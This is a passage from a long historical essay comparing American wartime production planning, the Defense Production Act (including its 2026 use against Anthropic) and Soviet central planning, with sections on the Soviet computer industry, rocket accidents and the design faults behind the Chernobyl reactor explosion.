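| 1941 | $8.5 billion |
| 1942 | $31.6 billion |
| 1943 | $56.4 billion |
| 1944 | $61.3 billion |

When the Plan became compulsory, monthly output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak, which annual figures don't show. The journalist Eliot Janeway, however, whose 1951 book shaped the favourable account of the Plan, credited it with the jump in output between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested the monthly series for changes in trend and found that growth sped up in January 1942, right after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943. Ammunition was an exception because its growth sped up again in February 1943, but that was still two months before the Plan's trial began.

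They also estimated the Plan's effect after allowing for how many unemployed workers factories could still hire. The estimate was positive for nearly every type of weapon but never statistically significant, so the data do not rule out a modest benefit. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of labour rose by about 12% between July 1943 and its peak a few months later. The Plan could have added at most that much there, and long production runs probably explain much of the rise.

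Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush of 1849, because the government offered good prices for weapons and companies and workers hurried to earn the money. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40% between 1939 and 1942. They also point out that Eberstadt's Controlled Materials Plan was a retreat from tighter control. The earlier Production Requirements Plan had covered a long list of materials and made the War Production Board decide what each plant could buy, whereas Eberstadt's plan covered three metals and left the details to agencies and contractors.

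This is strong evidence that the Plan did not rescue war production, but it does not show whether central direction as a whole helped. In 1942 the Board issued hundreds of orders that stopped or restricted the production of civilian goods, including cars. Without those orders, manufacturers would have had a financial reason to keep supplying their old customers, and weapons would probably have cost more or come later. The cuts that followed the feasibility dispute also came before the Plan took effect.

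### Higgs and Wilson on the war economy

The economic historian Robert Higgs doubts the output figures. The government often paid a contractor's costs plus a fee, so the price of a tank did not reliably reflect its worth, and adding up such prices can exaggerate output. Kuznets, who had a similar concern, estimated that in early 1943 war industries were only about 75% as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939. After he adjusted for this, war output still grew by 68% between 1942 and 1943, compared with 78% in the Board's munitions figures.

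Higgs also rejects the idea that the war made Americans prosperous. Unemployment fell largely because the armed forces took millions of people, and many goods that civilians wanted were rationed, shoddy or unavailable. He is persuasive about living standards, but his argument is much weaker against the narrower claim that the country got its weapons, since anyone can count ships and aircraft without using prices.

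A different criticism is that output could have been even higher. *Industrial Mobilization* blames inefficiency, and notes that setting up the agencies to run the war economy took from August 1939 to May 1943.

The historian Mark Wilson, in *Destructive Creation* (2016), emphasises how much of the war economy was public. The government paid for roughly two-thirds of new industrial plant, and often kept ownership while a private company ran the factory. Wilson argues that business leaders later played down this help and presented the victory as a triumph of free enterprise. His evidence weakens the comparison with a gold rush, because few prospectors had government funding for their mines. The aluminium company Alcoa had been slow to expand before the war, but tripled its production between 1941 and 1943 once public money removed most of the risk.

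Conditions for allocation were also unusually favourable. Officials rationed only a few materials, and nearly everyone agreed that winning the war came first. Private companies had experienced managers, and peacetime prices gave officials a starting point for estimating costs. People expected the controls to end with the war, and the Plan lasted only ten quarters. Planners who run a whole economy in peacetime lack most of these advantages.

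### The race to build Liberty ships

Central allocation helped to decide which shipyards got steel, but the yards still raced to build ships faster. The Maritime Commission ordered about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a single simple design. Its usual contract paid a higher fee for faster work, and it awarded pennants to yards that met their targets. The industrialist Henry Kaiser's yards competed openly. In September 1942 one in Oregon launched a ship ten days after laying the keel. Two months later his yard at Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* in under five days. That record was partly a stunt, because the Richmond workers had built large sections beforehand. But ordinary building times also fell, from about eight months for the first ships to around six weeks in 1943.

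To save time, the yards welded most of each hull instead of riveting it. A crack in a riveted ship usually stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can run from one plate to the next. In January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a new tanker from another Kaiser yard, broke nearly in two in calm water at its dock in Portland, Oregon. The secretary of the navy appointed a board of investigation that April.

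The board's final report, in 1946, covered 4,694 welded merchant ships, including the Liberty ships. Of these, 970, or about one in five, had fractures. In 24 ships the crack ran all the way across the main deck. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died.

The investigators blamed notches combined with brittle steel. Stress concentrates at a notch, such as a square hatch corner or a flaw in a weld, and much of the steel cracked easily from notches at the temperatures the ships sailed in. Fractures were most common in cold weather and heavy seas. Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge University, showed that the steel changed from tough to brittle as it cooled.

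Haste only partly caused the cracks. Even a careful yard using the same drawings and steel would have built ships with square hatch corners that could crack in the cold. But hurried or inexperienced welders left more flaws where cracks could start, and the economist Peter Thompson found in 2001 that a small part of the yards' productivity gain came from a decline in quality. Because the programme moved so fast, yards had also built hundreds of ships before anyone understood the problem.

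The remedies did not require the yards to slow down much. Builders rounded and strengthened the hatch corners. They also cut slots along the hull and covered them with riveted straps to keep cracks from running far. The Coast Guard and the Commission paid more attention to welding. Serious fractures became much less common. After the war, the societies that certify ships began to set standards for the steel.

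The risk may still have been worth taking, because enemy attacks killed thousands of American merchant sailors and a slower programme could have led to more deaths than the fractures did. This argument supports building ships quickly, but it is a much weaker justification for racing to set records.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress let most wartime controls lapse, then restored several of them in 1950, after the Korean War began. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. It also lets the president use loans and other incentives to expand production. In 1951 the government revived a version of the Controlled Materials Plan. The modern priority system has only two ratings, and the defence secretary or deputy secretary must approve the higher one for a Pentagon programme. This makes priorities inflation less likely.

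Presidents have used the powers of the Defense Production Act well beyond war. They have used it to keep gas and electricity flowing to California and to speed up baby formula production, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Donald Trump invoked it on 22 October 2026 to support oil production and refining. Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties now use it to subsidise favoured industries. This fits Higgs's thesis in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments keep some of the powers they gain in an emergency.

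In 2023, Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to make companies report on training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use a much stronger power under the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), thought Hegseth probably meant the part of the Act that compels companies to supply the government. Rozenshtein considered a demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety limits more extreme than a demand for the existing model without the contract's restrictions,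 but he thought the law was unsettled on both. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

Anthropic still refused. Trump then used the government's power as a customer rather than its power to compel. On 27 February he ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026).

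A less certain case involves Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI companies use. In November 2026 Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the company to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* cites a Washington Post story based on anonymous sources, and a Pentagon official denied the discussions took place. One of the sources said the government could have forced Nvidia to shift more production to military projects. Unless Nvidia could make more chips, its other customers would then have had to wait, much as civilian manufacturers waited for steel in 1942.

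## Soviet planning and the Soviet computer industry

The Soviet Union planned nearly all of its industry for about sixty years, mostly in peacetime, through the State Planning Committee, or Gosplan, whereas the American war economy rationed a few metals for ten quarters. One reason for Soviet planning was hostility to competition itself. *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* recounts that Friedrich Engels had contrasted the "definite plan" inside each capitalist factory with the "anarchy" of the market as a whole. Soviet leaders wanted to run the country more like a factory.

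Computers are a useful test of how planning affected a technology race. Soviet engineers were close behind the leaders around 1950 but far behind by the mid-1960s.

### How Gosplan balanced steel and coal

Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a table that compared the supply of one good with all its planned uses, in tonnes or other physical units. These tables were hard to balance because industries use each other's products. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes 0.1 tonnes of steel and 0.5 tonnes of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel. The planners want to deliver 100 tonnes of steel and 100 tonnes of coal to final users, such as builders, households and the army.

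If the mills and mines each produce 100 tonnes, they use up 20 tonnes of the steel and 50 of the coal themselves. The planners therefore raise the targets to 120 and 150. But the higher output takes 27 tonnes of steel and 60 of coal, so the planners have to raise the targets again.

| Round | Steel target (tonnes) | Coal target (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 150 |
| 2 | 127 | 160 |
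| 3 | 128.7 | 163.5 |
| 4 | 129.2 | 164.4 |
| Exact answer | 129.4 | 164.7 |

The exact answer comes from two equations:

steel = 100 + 0.1 × steel + 0.1 × coal

coal = 100 + 0.5 × steel

Putting the second into the first gives 0.85 × steel = 110. The finished balances look like this:

| Good | Used by steel mills | Used by coal mines | Final users | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 12.9 | 16.5 | 100 | 129.4 |
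| Coal | 64.7 | 0 | 100 | 164.7 |

Any later change affects both industries. If the army wants 10 more tonnes of steel, the mills must produce about 12 more tonnes (10 ÷ 0.85) and the mines about 6 more tonnes of coal. A planner who added only 10 tonnes of steel and the 5 tonnes of coal needed to make it would leave final users 1.5 tonnes of steel short.

Gosplan drafted the targets, enterprises sent back counter-proposals through their ministries, and the plan went through several rounds, according to P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning*. A complete plan would have covered at least hundreds of thousands of products. Planners instead grouped products into broad categories, so the planned supply of steel could match planned demand while a factory waited months for one kind of tube.

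Planners also had little time for corrections. If those in the example stopped at 120 tonnes of steel and 150 of coal, the mills and mines would use so much themselves that only 93 tonnes of steel and 90 of coal would be left for final users. Linz explains in *Material Balances* that when a good ran short, planners restricted supplies to low-priority sectors, usually the ones closest to consumers, rather than raising prices. If the army was due 40 of the 100 tonnes of steel planned for final users and received all 40, everyone else would get 53 tonnes instead of 60.

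### What managers did with their targets

The balances also depend on accurate figures, and managers had good reasons to mislead the planners. They expected high targets, so according to Linz they ordered more inputs than they needed and under-reported what they could produce. If the steel mills claim to need 0.6 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel instead of 0.5, the same equations give 131 tonnes of steel and 179 of coal. The plan still balances, but the mines dig 14 more tonnes of coal, nearly all of which ends up as a private reserve at the mills.

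Planners usually set a new target by adding a little to the last result. This gave managers an incentive to hide capacity, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory can make 110 tonnes a year and has a target of 100. The manager earns a bonus of 20 for meeting the target, plus 1 for each extra tonne, and next year's target will be this year's output plus 3. Full output earns 30 this year but raises the target to 113, which the factory cannot meet, so next year's bonus is zero. If the manager makes only 102 tonnes this year and just meets the target of 105 next year, the bonuses are 22 and 20. The manager gains 12 over the two years by holding back 13 tonnes.

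Bonuses also depended on meeting the target by a fixed date. Supplies often arrived late, so many factories were half idle at the beginning of the month and rushed to finish at the end, a pattern Soviet workers called "storming". Goods finished in the rush were often faulty, and late deliveries disrupted production at the factories waiting for them.

Waste seldom ruined a Soviet enterprise. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for an enterprise's expectation that the state will cover its losses. A Soviet enterprise had much less reason than a private firm to stop buying steel when another tonne would cost more than it brought in, so it took whatever it could get and stored the surplus. Kornai considered this a major cause of the shortages that planners were trying to manage.

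In *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), the American economist Joseph Berliner explained why Soviet managers had little incentive to introduce new products. A new product interrupted production and put the manager's bonus for that year at risk. It needed new materials from suppliers whose plans were already full, and official prices seldom made it much more profitable than the old one. If it succeeded, the planners raised the target. A manager who kept making the old product lost no customers, because they had no other supplier. Berliner suggested that competition drives innovation less like Adam Smith's invisible hand than like an "invisible foot" that kicks firms into changing.

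### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Better bonuses might have solved some of these problems. But in 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had described a problem that would remain even if every manager were honest and hard-working. He argued that without private ownership of mines, machines and factories, there would be no market for them and so no meaningful prices. Planners would then know many ways to make a product but not which was cheapest.

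Suppose engineers invent a mining method that saves 0.05 tonnes of steel but takes two more hours of labour per tonne of coal. Material balances can show whether there is enough steel and labour for either method, but not which is better. If steel is 100 roubles a tonne and labour is 3 roubles an hour, the new method saves 5 roubles of steel but uses 6 roubles of extra labour, so the old one is better. If steel is 150 roubles a tonne, the new method saves 7.50 roubles of steel and is better. The comparison is only useful if the prices reflect what other users would have done with the steel and labour.

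The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find such prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for steel, tell managers to produce as cheaply as they could at the announced prices, and raise the price if steel ran short or lower it if steel piled up. In a 1960s essay, he suggested that a computer could solve all the equations at once, which made the market look like an outdated calculating device.

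Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, thought Lange had assumed away the hard part of planning, which was gathering the facts. In 1945 he argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, who often could not write them down. A foreman knows which machine is about to fail, and a shipper knows which boat has room. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it without needing to know why. Hayek later added that competition uncovers facts nobody knows until firms try, such as which new products people want.

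Soviet practice is not a test of Lange's proposal, because the planners kept most prices fixed for years and allocated goods by quantity. It counts against the strongest reading of Mises, since the Soviet economy produced steel, tractors and rockets for decades. But Soviet planners were less isolated than the planners in Mises's argument, because they could look up prices on world markets and copy products that had already succeeded there.

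### The decision to copy IBM

Soviet engineers had a stored-program electronic computer running in 1951, the first in continental Europe. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979). The American lead then widened. IBM and its competitors already sold office machines to thousands of businesses and found that the same customers wanted computers for payrolls and records. The Soviet Union had no such industry and used its computers mainly for scientific calculation.

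The Soviet armed forces did not press the computer industry for more, although they could have. The Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 of the military's main computers, the M-20 and M-220, in about 15 years, whereas IBM built more than 14,000 of one series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thinks the military could have obtained transistor computers before 1964 at a price it could afford, and infers that it chose not to.

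By the 1960s economic planners wanted computers for record-keeping, but the existing machines were poorly suited to it. Customers had to repair the computers and write most of the programs themselves. They also modified the hardware, so a program written for one machine often would not run on another of the same model.

IBM had solved this problem with the System/360, announced in 1964, a family of small and large computers that could run the same programs. The Soviet Ural-10 series, a family of three computers, came out at about the same time. Soviet factories probably made no more than 1,000 of them, while IBM had built over 35,000 System/360 computers by 1970.

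V. K. Levin, who led the design study for a new Soviet computer family, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that an official commission decided in January 1967 to reproduce a foreign design exactly enough to run its software. The government approved the project that December but settled on IBM only at the end of 1969, after considering British and German machines. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalls that a senior Soviet official had leaked a decision to follow the System/360 about ten years before the article. IBM had barely announced the machine at the time, so the leak probably described an intention rather than a settled project.

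The planners had sensible reasons to copy IBM. Nobody in the Soviet Union had written comparable software, and IBM's was plentiful and well documented. Soviet bookshops sold translated manuals. The British company ICL and the German company Siemens offered licences for less than IBM's, but the government did not provide the foreign currency in time. East Germany was already copying IBM and wanted its allies to do the same.

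According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the Soviet Union mainly wanted to avoid the risk of choosing a design that might fail, and software was a less important consideration. This closely resembles Berliner's account of the factory manager, except that here the whole ministry avoided the risk.

Sergei Lebedev, the country's most eminent computer designer, had doubts about the plan. He saw no advantage in making large and small machines compatible, because he expected them to do quite different work. The success of the System/360 suggests that customers did want compatibility, though Lebedev was also calling for computer networks when few officials took them seriously.

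### What the copies achieved

The new family's official name was the Unified System, but most people called it Ryad, the Russian word for "series". Five East European allies joined the project, which came to involve 70 to 80 organisations and several hundred thousand people. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, call the result "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. Levin objects that the designers copied only what a programmer would see and developed their own circuits. That is a real difference, but even close copying took a lot of work. East Germany, which copied IBM's hardware most closely, still needed at least 7,000 person-years of engineering to reach a production prototype.

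Production began in late 1972, more than two years late. A Soviet planning official had hinted in 1971 that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available by 1975. The actual total was about 1,700, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), and the machines were slower and had much less memory than their designers had promised:

| Model and main producer | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Typical memory |
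|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010, Hungary | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020, Soviet Union | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030, Soviet Union | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040, East Germany | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was behind in every kind of general-purpose computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates when each country first delivered similar civilian products:

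| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Computer memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes (the Ryad family) | 7–8 years |
| Magnetic discs | About 10 years |

These dates understate the gap because they don't account for how many machines the factories made or how well the machines worked. The CIA thought that allowing for both would add about four years to the lag in mainframes. Western and Japanese companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

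These are intelligence estimates, based partly on brochures and émigrés' recollections. But Levin, who defends the project in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, also admits that the machines were unreliable and that the organisations building them coordinated poorly. The first attempt to unite the main institutes failed because their directors refused to merge.

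Copying kept the Soviet Union a roughly constant number of years behind IBM, because work on a copy could not start until there was an original to imitate. Both the first Ryad models, based on the System/360, and the second series, based on its successor, came out seven to eight years after the originals. Original designs might not have done better. The fastest Soviet machine of the 1960s, the BESM-6, was Lebedev's own design, and it suffered from the same slow memory and unreliable peripherals as the copies.

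Supplies were a more basic problem. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a type the firm was abandoning that year. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, about 4% of capacity. The shortfall came from poor Soviet metal, since the Japanese equipment worked. Unlike an American computer company, a Soviet factory usually couldn't change its supplier and had to take what the plan assigned.

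Planning explains only part of the lag. Western governments restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc, and even British, French and West German companies struggled against IBM. East Germany, with the same kind of economy and the same IBM design as the Soviet Union, got much better results. Its ES-1040 was highly reliable and could run IBM's operating system without changes. East German engineers had better access to Western parts and seem to have worked more carefully.

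### The rejected national network

Some Soviet scientists hoped computers would fix economic planning. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed opening military computers to civilian economic work. The army did not want to share them, according to getAbstract, and Kitov lost his post. From 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov developed a much larger scheme, later called OGAS. Thousands of local terminals would send data from enterprises to regional centres and on to Moscow, so that planners could see what was happening in near real time.

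The scheme spent eight years moving between ministries. The Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan each wanted to control it, and the finance ministry did not want its rivals to have it. In October 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, declined to fund the full network and instead let ministries build their own systems, many of which could not exchange data. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces how officials kept revising the proposals as they circulated. Other attempts followed, but none made between 1959 and 1989 produced a national network (Peters, 2016, *How not to network a nation*).

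Peters blames the Soviet failure to build a national computer network on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. He contrasts this with the American development of ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, which relied on government money and close cooperation among researchers.

His evidence about the ministries is persuasive, but the comparison is a little unfair to Glushkov. ARPANET began in 1969 by linking a few research computers, whereas OGAS was meant to help run a whole economy. A smaller Soviet project might have met less opposition. Even a working OGAS would not have removed the ratchet effect. Managers who wrote false figures on paper could have typed them into a terminal, unless the system measured output automatically.

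### Could AI make planning work?

Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) observes that since the 1930s, supporters of planning have answered its critics by pointing to the next generation of computers. The latest version of this argument relies on AI. FEE, a free-market foundation that opposes the idea, cites a 2019 article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* which argued that large datasets and powerful algorithms might make a planned economy work. Other supporters point to Walmart and Amazon, which already plan the movement of millions of products without internal markets.

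If an economy has a million products and each needs 100 others, one round of the steel-and-coal calculation takes 100 million multiplications, which a laptop can now do in about a second. Even the slow ES-1020 could have finished a round within a day if someone had supplied the numbers. Storing them would have been awkward but possible. At eight characters each, they would have filled about 110 of the small discs that most Ryad machines used. It was harder to collect 100 million accurate figures from managers who had reasons to falsify them.

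Faster computers help planners find the best plan, which takes far more computing than finding one that balances. Gmeiner and Harper (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and economic planning*, accept that AI gives reason to question the old case against planning. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that the debate has revived because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle.

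Their followers reply that the debate was never mainly about computing power. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* stresses profit and loss. Engineers can describe many projects that would work, but investors learn which were worth doing only when customers pay for the results or refuse to. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint, argues that people who think AI has solved Hayek's problem misjudge what knowledge AI models contain. On this view, Walmart can plan because it buys and sells at market prices and loses money when its plans are wrong.

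AI weakens part of Hayek's argument, since sensors and sales records now capture many facts that once only a foreman knew. AI helps less with facts that do not exist yet, such as how much people will value a product nobody has made. Managers may also still benefit from giving the planner false data. AI could help the planner detect some of it, but could also help managers make it more convincing.

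Econlib's *Socialist Fantasies* objects that even if computers could run an economy, as the economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott have long argued, people would still have to decide whether they want to live under such a system.

### Growth under the plans

The Soviet economy had successes, and the economic historian Robert Allen makes the best case for them in *Farm to Factory* (2003). He argues that the Soviet Union should be compared with countries that were about as poor in the 1920s, such as those of Latin America and much of Asia, rather than with Western Europe. By that standard, the Soviet economy was one of the most successful of the twentieth century. On the estimates he uses, output per person roughly quadrupled between 1928 and 1970.

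Allen thinks the soft budget constraint helped at first. A private factory stops hiring when another worker would produce less than the wage. In the 1930s the Soviet countryside had millions of people who added little to the harvest, and factories under pressure to meet output targets hired them anyway. Total output rose even if the extra workers produced less than their wages. Once the surplus labour was gone, around 1970, hiring this way only wasted workers. Allen also blames the later slowdown on bad investments, such as refitting old factories, and on the diversion of researchers to military work.

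Other economists doubt that the plans were needed for this growth. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues estimated in 2013 that an economy following the trends of Tsarist Russia would have done about as well by 1940. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how Tsarist Russia would have developed. Allen himself finds that the forced collectivisation of farms added little to industrial growth, and the famine that followed it killed more than five million people.

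His account fits the computer industry well. In 1930 planners knew what a modern economy needed because richer countries already had it. They needed steelworks, power stations and tractor factories, none of which would be obsolete in five years. Planners are at much less of a disadvantage when the technology they want changes slowly. Computers changed so quickly that a design could be out of date before a factory had learned to make it well.

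### Rockets and military inspectors

Space and weapons technology also changed quickly, but the Soviet Union sometimes led in these fields. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961. The same planners and ministries were involved, so the explanation must be what the state did differently.

Military projects came first when supplies ran short. The CIA noted that in the early 1970s, when Soviet factories produced few good integrated circuits, the armed forces took the better ones before the factories making Ryad computers received any. The same priority helped the secret biological weapons programme, and it meant that missile designers rarely had to wait for metal.

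The state also kept rival design teams. Mikoyan's and Sukhoi's bureaus competed to design fighters, and three main bureaus, under Sergei Korolev, Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, competed to design missiles. The state could cancel a losing bureau's project. This rivalry created, without a market, some of the competitive pressure that Berliner called the "invisible foot".

Military customers could also refuse bad work. The defence ministry, which would have to use the weapons, stationed its own officers in the factories to test products and reject faulty ones. A civilian factory's quality inspectors worked for its director and, like the director, usually lost their bonuses if the factory missed its target, so they had much the same conflict of interest as the steamboat inspectors of 1838.

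In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev tried to copy the defence industry's inspection system by placing state inspectors in about 1,500 civilian enterprises. The inspectors rejected so many goods that factories missed their targets and workers lost pay, and the government soon relaxed the system. The civilian factories had gained inspectors but not the better materials that military plants received. This suggests that inspection worked in the defence industry partly because its plants had priority for the materials they needed to pass.

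Priority could not do the same for the whole economy, because a factory gains no advantage from priority if every other factory has it too. American officials had found this with their A-1 ratings in 1941. The military also got some of its higher quality by taking the best parts and leaving the rest for civilian use. If a plant makes 100 chips and the army takes the best 20, the plant's average chip is no better, and the computer factories must work with what is left.

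Even with priority, the space programme had too few computers, which Goodman considers one reason the Americans overtook it. Rivalry between bureaus also divided the effort to reach the moon. Korolev quarrelled with the leading engine designer over fuel, and Chelomei pursued a separate lunar project for years. The huge N1 rocket failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972.

### Did planning reduce racing?

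Under central planning, no Soviet computer factory had to rush out a product because another might take its customers, and progress was slower as a result. But there is little sign that enterprises used the time to be more careful. Factories hurried to meet the monthly plan instead, and the CIA reported that they often sacrificed quality control to do it. Rivalry moved from the market into the bureaucracy, where directors and ministries competed for supplies, money and influence, as Glushkov discovered.

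The state could also direct the whole country's effort toward competing with a foreign rival. Western estimates in the 1980s commonly put Soviet military spending at around 15% of national output, more than twice the American share. The leadership considered the missile race important, but for years it saw little value in the computing race, which it joined late and far behind. Under central allocation, a few people's judgement of which technologies mattered replaced thousands of separate decisions.

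Those few people could also impose a deadline that nobody below them could safely refuse. In October 1960 Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, was pressing to launch Yangel's new R-16 missile before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. When the missile developed faults on the launch pad, he had technicians repair it without draining the fuel, and he sat nearby to hurry them. An engine ignited, and the explosion killed about a hundred people, including Nedelin. The government said he had died in a plane crash and did not publicly admit what had happened until 1989.

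## Soviet nuclear reactors and the Chernobyl accident

Soviet nuclear power stations, like Soviet computer factories, had no commercial rivals. Even so, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, in the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. The accident is evidence that commercial competition is not the main reason people cut corners on safety.

### The plutonium works in the Urals

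The Soviet nuclear industry grew out of a race with the United States. After American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of building a Soviet bomb. Soldiers and prisoners built a secret plutonium plant, later known as Mayak, in the southern Urals. Its first reactor started in June 1948 and supplied the plutonium for the Soviet test of August 1949. In their hurry, managers let workers receive large doses of radiation and poured highly radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream drank from.

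On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste at the works exploded. Its cooling had failed, so the waste heated up and dried out, leaving explosive salts. Most of the radioactive material fell close to the tank, but about a tenth drifted north-east over a strip some 300 kilometres long. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people, many of them only months later, and did not tell them why. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

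The weapons ministry that ran the works also supervised power reactor design. According to a later account from the Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading nuclear research centre, years of running military reactors without accidents had convinced the designers that correct written instructions guaranteed safety.

### Two faults in the reactor

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. Neutrons split uranium more easily if something slows them down. In the Chernobyl design, the RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons, while water carried heat away from the fuel and absorbed some neutrons. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, so the power could rise, and the extra heat then made more steam. In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens when the water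 boils away.

The strength of this effect mattered because operators can control a reactor only as long as the chain reaction depends on neutrons released late. When atoms split, they release more than 99% of their neutrons instantly and the rest, roughly half a percent, seconds later. If one generation of neutrons lasts a thousandth of a second and a fault raises the number of neutrons in each generation by 1%, twice the late share, the instant neutrons alone grow by about 0.5% a generation. That would multiply the power more than a hundredfold in a second if nothing else changed.

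*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimates that losing all the cooling water from an RBMK in normal operation would have increased reactivity by four to five times the delayed neutron fraction, the share of neutrons released late. With fresh fuel, the same loss would have weakened the reaction. The designers had accepted a design in which steam greatly strengthened the reaction, partly to get more energy out of each load of fuel.

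The other fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons. Most had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When operators pulled one of these rods all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed that water aside. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the core rose before the absorbing part arrived.

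An emergency shutdown sent the rods down together and took 18 seconds. How well it worked depended on the "reactivity margin", which measured how much absorption the rods already in the core provided, expressed as a number of standard rods. Soviet calculations made after the accident gave these results:

| Reactivity margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong braking |
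| About 15 rods, the minimum under the rules | Weak braking for the first 6 seconds |
| 7 rods | Added power for the first 8 seconds |

The operators could not easily check this margin. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time, and no alarm sounded if the margin fell too low.

### What the designers knew before 1986

Engineers measured the steam effect at the first large RBMK, near Leningrad, from 1973. On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel in that reactor broke and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but in May 1976 a weapons ministry commission recommended work on a faster shutdown system, which suggests its members suspected the design. The staff had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods, as the Chernobyl operators later did. Nobody told the operators of other RBMKs the real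 cause.

The designers then switched to slightly richer fuel and added automatic controls, but the steam effect became almost as strong as before once the fuel had aged. In 1977 the chief designer proposed sending an extra set of short rods up into the bottom of the core during an emergency, but most plants, including Chernobyl, did not adopt the proposal.

Late in 1983, tests of new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl itself revealed the rod fault. In December the Kurchatov Institute warned that the fault was extremely dangerous and proposed redesigning the rods. In February 1984 the design institute told all RBMK plants that it planned to bar operators from fully withdrawing more than 150 of the 211 rods. It never imposed the limit, and even that limit would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. The plants had been told of the effect, but their operators still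 did not know that the emergency button might fail when few rods were in the core.

Many specialists believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. They also lacked good calculations. Soviet computing lagged, so adequate three-dimensional models of the reactor became available only shortly before the accident. Because RBMKs supplied a large share of the electricity in some areas, the designers intended the shutdown system to reduce power gradually in most emergencies instead of stopping the reactor.

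Officials announced most of the necessary changes less than six weeks after the explosion, so a lack of ideas had not caused the delay. The changes included extra neutron absorbers, a minimum margin of 30 rods, and a rule that kept the ordinary rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

### One ministry and a weak regulator

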